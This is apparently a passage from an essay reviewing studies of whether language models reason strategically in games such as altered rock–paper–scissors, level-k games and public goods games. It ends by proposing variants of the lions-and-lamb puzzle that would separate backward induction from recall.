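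Many models moved towards cooperation, but the Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 players were more hesitant. They may have recalled defection as the standard answer to a prisoner's dilemma. They may also have been cautious, since defecting guarantees at least 2 and cooperating only 1. Cooperation is just as hard to interpret, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 had already cooperated with copies of themselves in all 16 rounds of the ordinary game. Cooperating again would not show that they had taken the new payoffs into account.

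In the altered rock–paper–scissors, the stakes are three times as high when rock meets paper. Many models still played the three moves about equally often, which is the solution to the ordinary game. The new solution is easy to find. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, then rock earns s − 3p on average, paper earns 3r − s, and scissors earns p − r. These are equal when s = 3p = 3r, so each player should choose scissors 60 per cent of the time and the other two moves 20 per cent each.

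Georgousis and colleagues take a shift towards the moves with higher payoffs as a sign of real adaptation. Only paper can win the triple stake, but a model that had solved the game would mostly play scissors, and would play paper no more often than rock. Paper is the best reply to an opponent who picks at random, so a model that favours it may have taken account of the new payoffs but reasoned only one step.

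If a game's payoffs are random, its solution can't have been published in advance. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, filled their payoff tables with random whole numbers and asked for a solution. It mainly tested one fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model answered the textbook games perfectly, but on random tables it succeeded 34 per cent of the time when each player had two moves, 18 per cent with three and 2 per cent with five.

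These figures count the best of four attempts. To score an attempt, the researchers added up how much each player could gain by switching to a best reply and divided the total by twice the range of payoffs. An attempt succeeded if its score was below 0.10. Playing all three moves equally often in the altered rock–paper–scissors would narrowly fail, with a score of 0.11.

The model succeeded on 34 per cent of the two-move tables, while the simple rule of always choosing the move with the best worst case would have succeeded on 72 per cent. Adding solved examples to the prompt cut the model's success on these tables to 10 per cent. Nie and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to match the examples instead of calculating.

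The fall from 34 to 2 per cent is weaker evidence about the lions. When no payoffs are tied, about two-thirds of random two-move tables have a solution in which neither player randomises, but only about 4 per cent of five-move tables do. Most of the larger tables therefore require calculating exact probabilities, which the lions' game never does. The model also had to write the probabilities in a fixed format, and a larger model produced a readable answer only 8 per cent of the time on the same task.

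Training improved the results, and what the model learned carried over to larger games. After learning from solved tables with two or three moves, it succeeded on 61 per cent of five-move tables, or 33 per cent if only its first attempt counted. It also solved 95 per cent of twelve-move tables that contained a three-move game plus extra moves that sensible players would rule out, compared with about 1 per cent of ordinary twelve-move tables. The model might not have ruled out the extra moves one after another, which would be close to backward induction. Every payoff in the added rows was lower than any in the original game, so it might have picked those rows out by the size of their payoffs alone.

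### Ten steps of reasoning about an opponent

Zhang and Sarkar designed their games so that each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. Besides the ring game, they adapted three published ones. In the first, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount, plus 24 for being 2 below the other player or 8 for being 1 below. The published version uses numbers from 11 to 20, so recalling its answer would not help here. In the all-pay auction, both players pay their bids of 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins 12. In the Nash demand game, two players each demand part of a prize of 20. If the demands are compatible, both players receive what they demanded. If not, the player who demanded less receives 80 per cent of that demand and the other gets nothing.

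The researchers either told the model how many steps its opponent reasoned or showed it 30 of the opponent's past moves. The right answer took one to ten steps. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right. The other three models are Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. The last column uses the least noisy of three kinds of record.

| Game | Told the depth: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Told the depth: other three models | Shown past moves: all four models |
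|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49 | 88.5–91 | 80.5–90.5 |
| Ring game | 41 | 71–87 | 55–66 |
| All-pay auction | 54 | 87.5–92.5 | 10–18 |
| Nash demand game | 49 | 83.5–88 | 0.5–2.5 |

When the models knew the opponent's depth, most of their errors were small. Every model was within one step of the right depth more than 80 per cent of the time in every game, and Sonnet was at least 91 per cent of the time. Sonnet's individual steps were mostly correct, but beyond depth four it tended to stop one step early. The prompts also changed there, from describing the opponent in words to giving a level number, so the new wording may have caused the error. Stopping one step early gives a nearly right answer in these games, but in the lion puzzle it would reverse the answer.

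Only the ring game reliably detects when a model is extending a pattern, so the scores of 71 to 87 per cent in that game are the best evidence that these three models carried out the steps. However, the prompts told the models what to do. For deeper opponents, they explained that a player at each level responds to one a level lower, and described how a level-0 player behaves.

The players in these games also move at once, so none of them moves last. The games test whether a model can reason about what one player expects another to expect, which the lion puzzle also requires. But the prompt supplies the starting point, so a model could do well on all four games and still not think of starting from the last lion.

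The very low scores in the last column are weaker evidence about the models than they seem, because a model got credit only for the best reply to its opponent's most common move, and the opponent often made other moves. The next table uses the study's formula for this noise to calculate what different replies would earn on average against an opponent who reasons three steps.

| Game | Reply counted as right | Its average payoff | Best reply | Its average payoff |
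|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 62 | 84.8 | 62 | 84.8 |
| Ring game | 18 | 19.2 | 20 | 20.0 |
| All-pay auction | 4 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Nash demand game | 16 | 5.7 | 13 | 9.4 |

In the Nash demand game, this opponent demands 17 about 44 per cent of the time and usually a little less otherwise. Demanding 16 earns 12.8 if the opponent demands 17, but almost always nothing if it demands less. Demanding 13 earns only 10.4, but succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. A model that made good use of the record could therefore score close to zero. The models did worst where the best reply was furthest ahead of the reply scored as correct. In the all-pay auction, where these two replies are one step apart, 77.5 to 89.5 per cent of answers were within one step. Much of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from the scoring rather than from a failure to infer how the opponent reasoned.

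### Knowing that a game ends

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working paper from June 2026, looked for backward induction in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In its public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, to keep or put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the group gains but the contributor loses 0.6. Players who care only about their own tokens should contribute nothing in the last round and, by backward induction, nothing in any earlier round.

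People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less. In the study's human data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. But when the prompt pointed out the final round, the model kept giving its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. The study concludes that the model recalled a general link between a fixed end and less cooperation rather than reasoning back from the last round.

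That explanation fits the results, but as in the prisoner's dilemma, the last round requires only a comparison of payoffs. A model that contributes in that round may have failed to compare them, or it may have a goal other than collecting tokens for itself. The largest model also gave more when told that the others gave more, as many people do. A player that expects cooperation to last through the final round lacks the starting point for backward induction, which is the expectation that no one will contribute in that round.

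According to the study, larger models might use backward induction, because Affonso found that some of them defect in the last round. But this is common textbook advice, so a model could have recalled it.

### Inside the models

Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, recorded the internal activity of four open models as they played 144 one-shot games with two moves for each player. From these recordings, a simple classifier could predict fairly well which move the payoffs favoured for the model and which move the model chose, but it did no better than chance at predicting which move the payoffs favoured for the opponent.

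A lion needs the equivalent information about the lion behind it. The models may still have encoded this information in a form the classifier could not detect, since it only tested for simple patterns in the final layer. A one-shot game against an unknown opponent also gives a model less reason to consider the other player's payoffs than a line of lions does.

Two of the models, versions of Qwen2.5 from before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, made almost the same choices. In the later version, but not the earlier one, a stronger internal signal of the model's own incentive was associated with a greater tendency to choose the standard solution, even when the payoffs were equally favourable. The effect was small, about five percentage points for a typical difference in the signal, but it suggests that two models can reach the same answers in different ways. Correct answers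 to the lions puzzle would therefore not be enough to show whether a model had worked them out or recalled them.

### Lions puzzles with different answers

Small changes to the lions puzzle can at least distinguish a model that uses backward induction from one that recalls the rule. In each version below, the lions know the rules and one another's preferences, except where noted in the table, and a lion can eat only a sleeping animal.

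| Change to the puzzle | Lamb with 9 lions | Lamb with 10 lions | Lions alive at the end, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | eaten | lives | 10 |
| The last lion is full, and everyone knows it | lives | eaten | 10 |
| The last lion is full, but only it knows | eaten | lives | 10 |
| Lions stay awake after eating | eaten | eaten | 10 |
| Lions would rather eat and be eaten than go hungry | eaten | eaten | 1 |

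If everyone knows that the last lion is full, the others can reason as if it were not there, so the lamb is eaten when N is even instead of when N is odd. A model that repeats the usual rule will therefore be wrong for every N. If it instead leaves out the full lion and applies the rule to the others, it will be right and will have understood what the rule depends on.

When only the last lion knows that it is full, the others still fear it, so the outcome stays the same. A model that gives the same answer to both versions may be counting hungry lions without accounting for what the lions know about one another.

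If lions stay awake after eating, the first lion is in no danger and eats the lamb however many other lions there are. This takes no backward reasoning, so a model that solves the original puzzle but fails here has probably recognised the story and missed the change. The remembered rule happens to give the right answer when the number of lions is odd, so ten lions make a better test than nine.

Lions that would rather die than go hungry also always eat, so with ten lions only the last survives. A model that says the lamb lives may be relying on the usual solution or assuming that animals put survival first, and its written reasons might show which. Asking how many lions survive also helps, because a model that answers "eaten" whenever the wording looks unusual is unlikely to get both counts, ten and one, right.

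As in the chameleon study, each version should also appear with a different story, for example about ministers who can overthrow a ruler. A model that fails only when the story has lions is probably remembering the original puzzle. Failure with both stories suggests that the model has trouble with the reasoning itself. The experimenter should choose all the puzzles before seeing any answers, to avoid selecting those that models happen to get wrong.

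Published variations can end up in training data too, but new ones are easy to generate. Suppose each lion in a line of ten is ordinary, full or desperate, and everyone knows which is which. A full lion never eats, a desperate lion eats even if the next lion is sure to eat it, and an ordinary lion reasons as in the original puzzle. That gives 59,049 different lines.

Suppose, for example, that of seven lions, lion 5 is full, lion 7 is desperate and the rest are ordinary. Lion 5 would decline, so lion 4 would eat, lion 3 would decline, lion 2 would eat and lion 1 declines. The lamb lives, although under the usual rule for seven lions it would die. Lions 6 and 7 make no difference, so a solver can start from lion 5, the first in line that is not ordinary. Moving that lion further back makes the chain of reasoning longer, so an experimenter could vary its position to measure how many steps a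 model can take before it makes a mistake.
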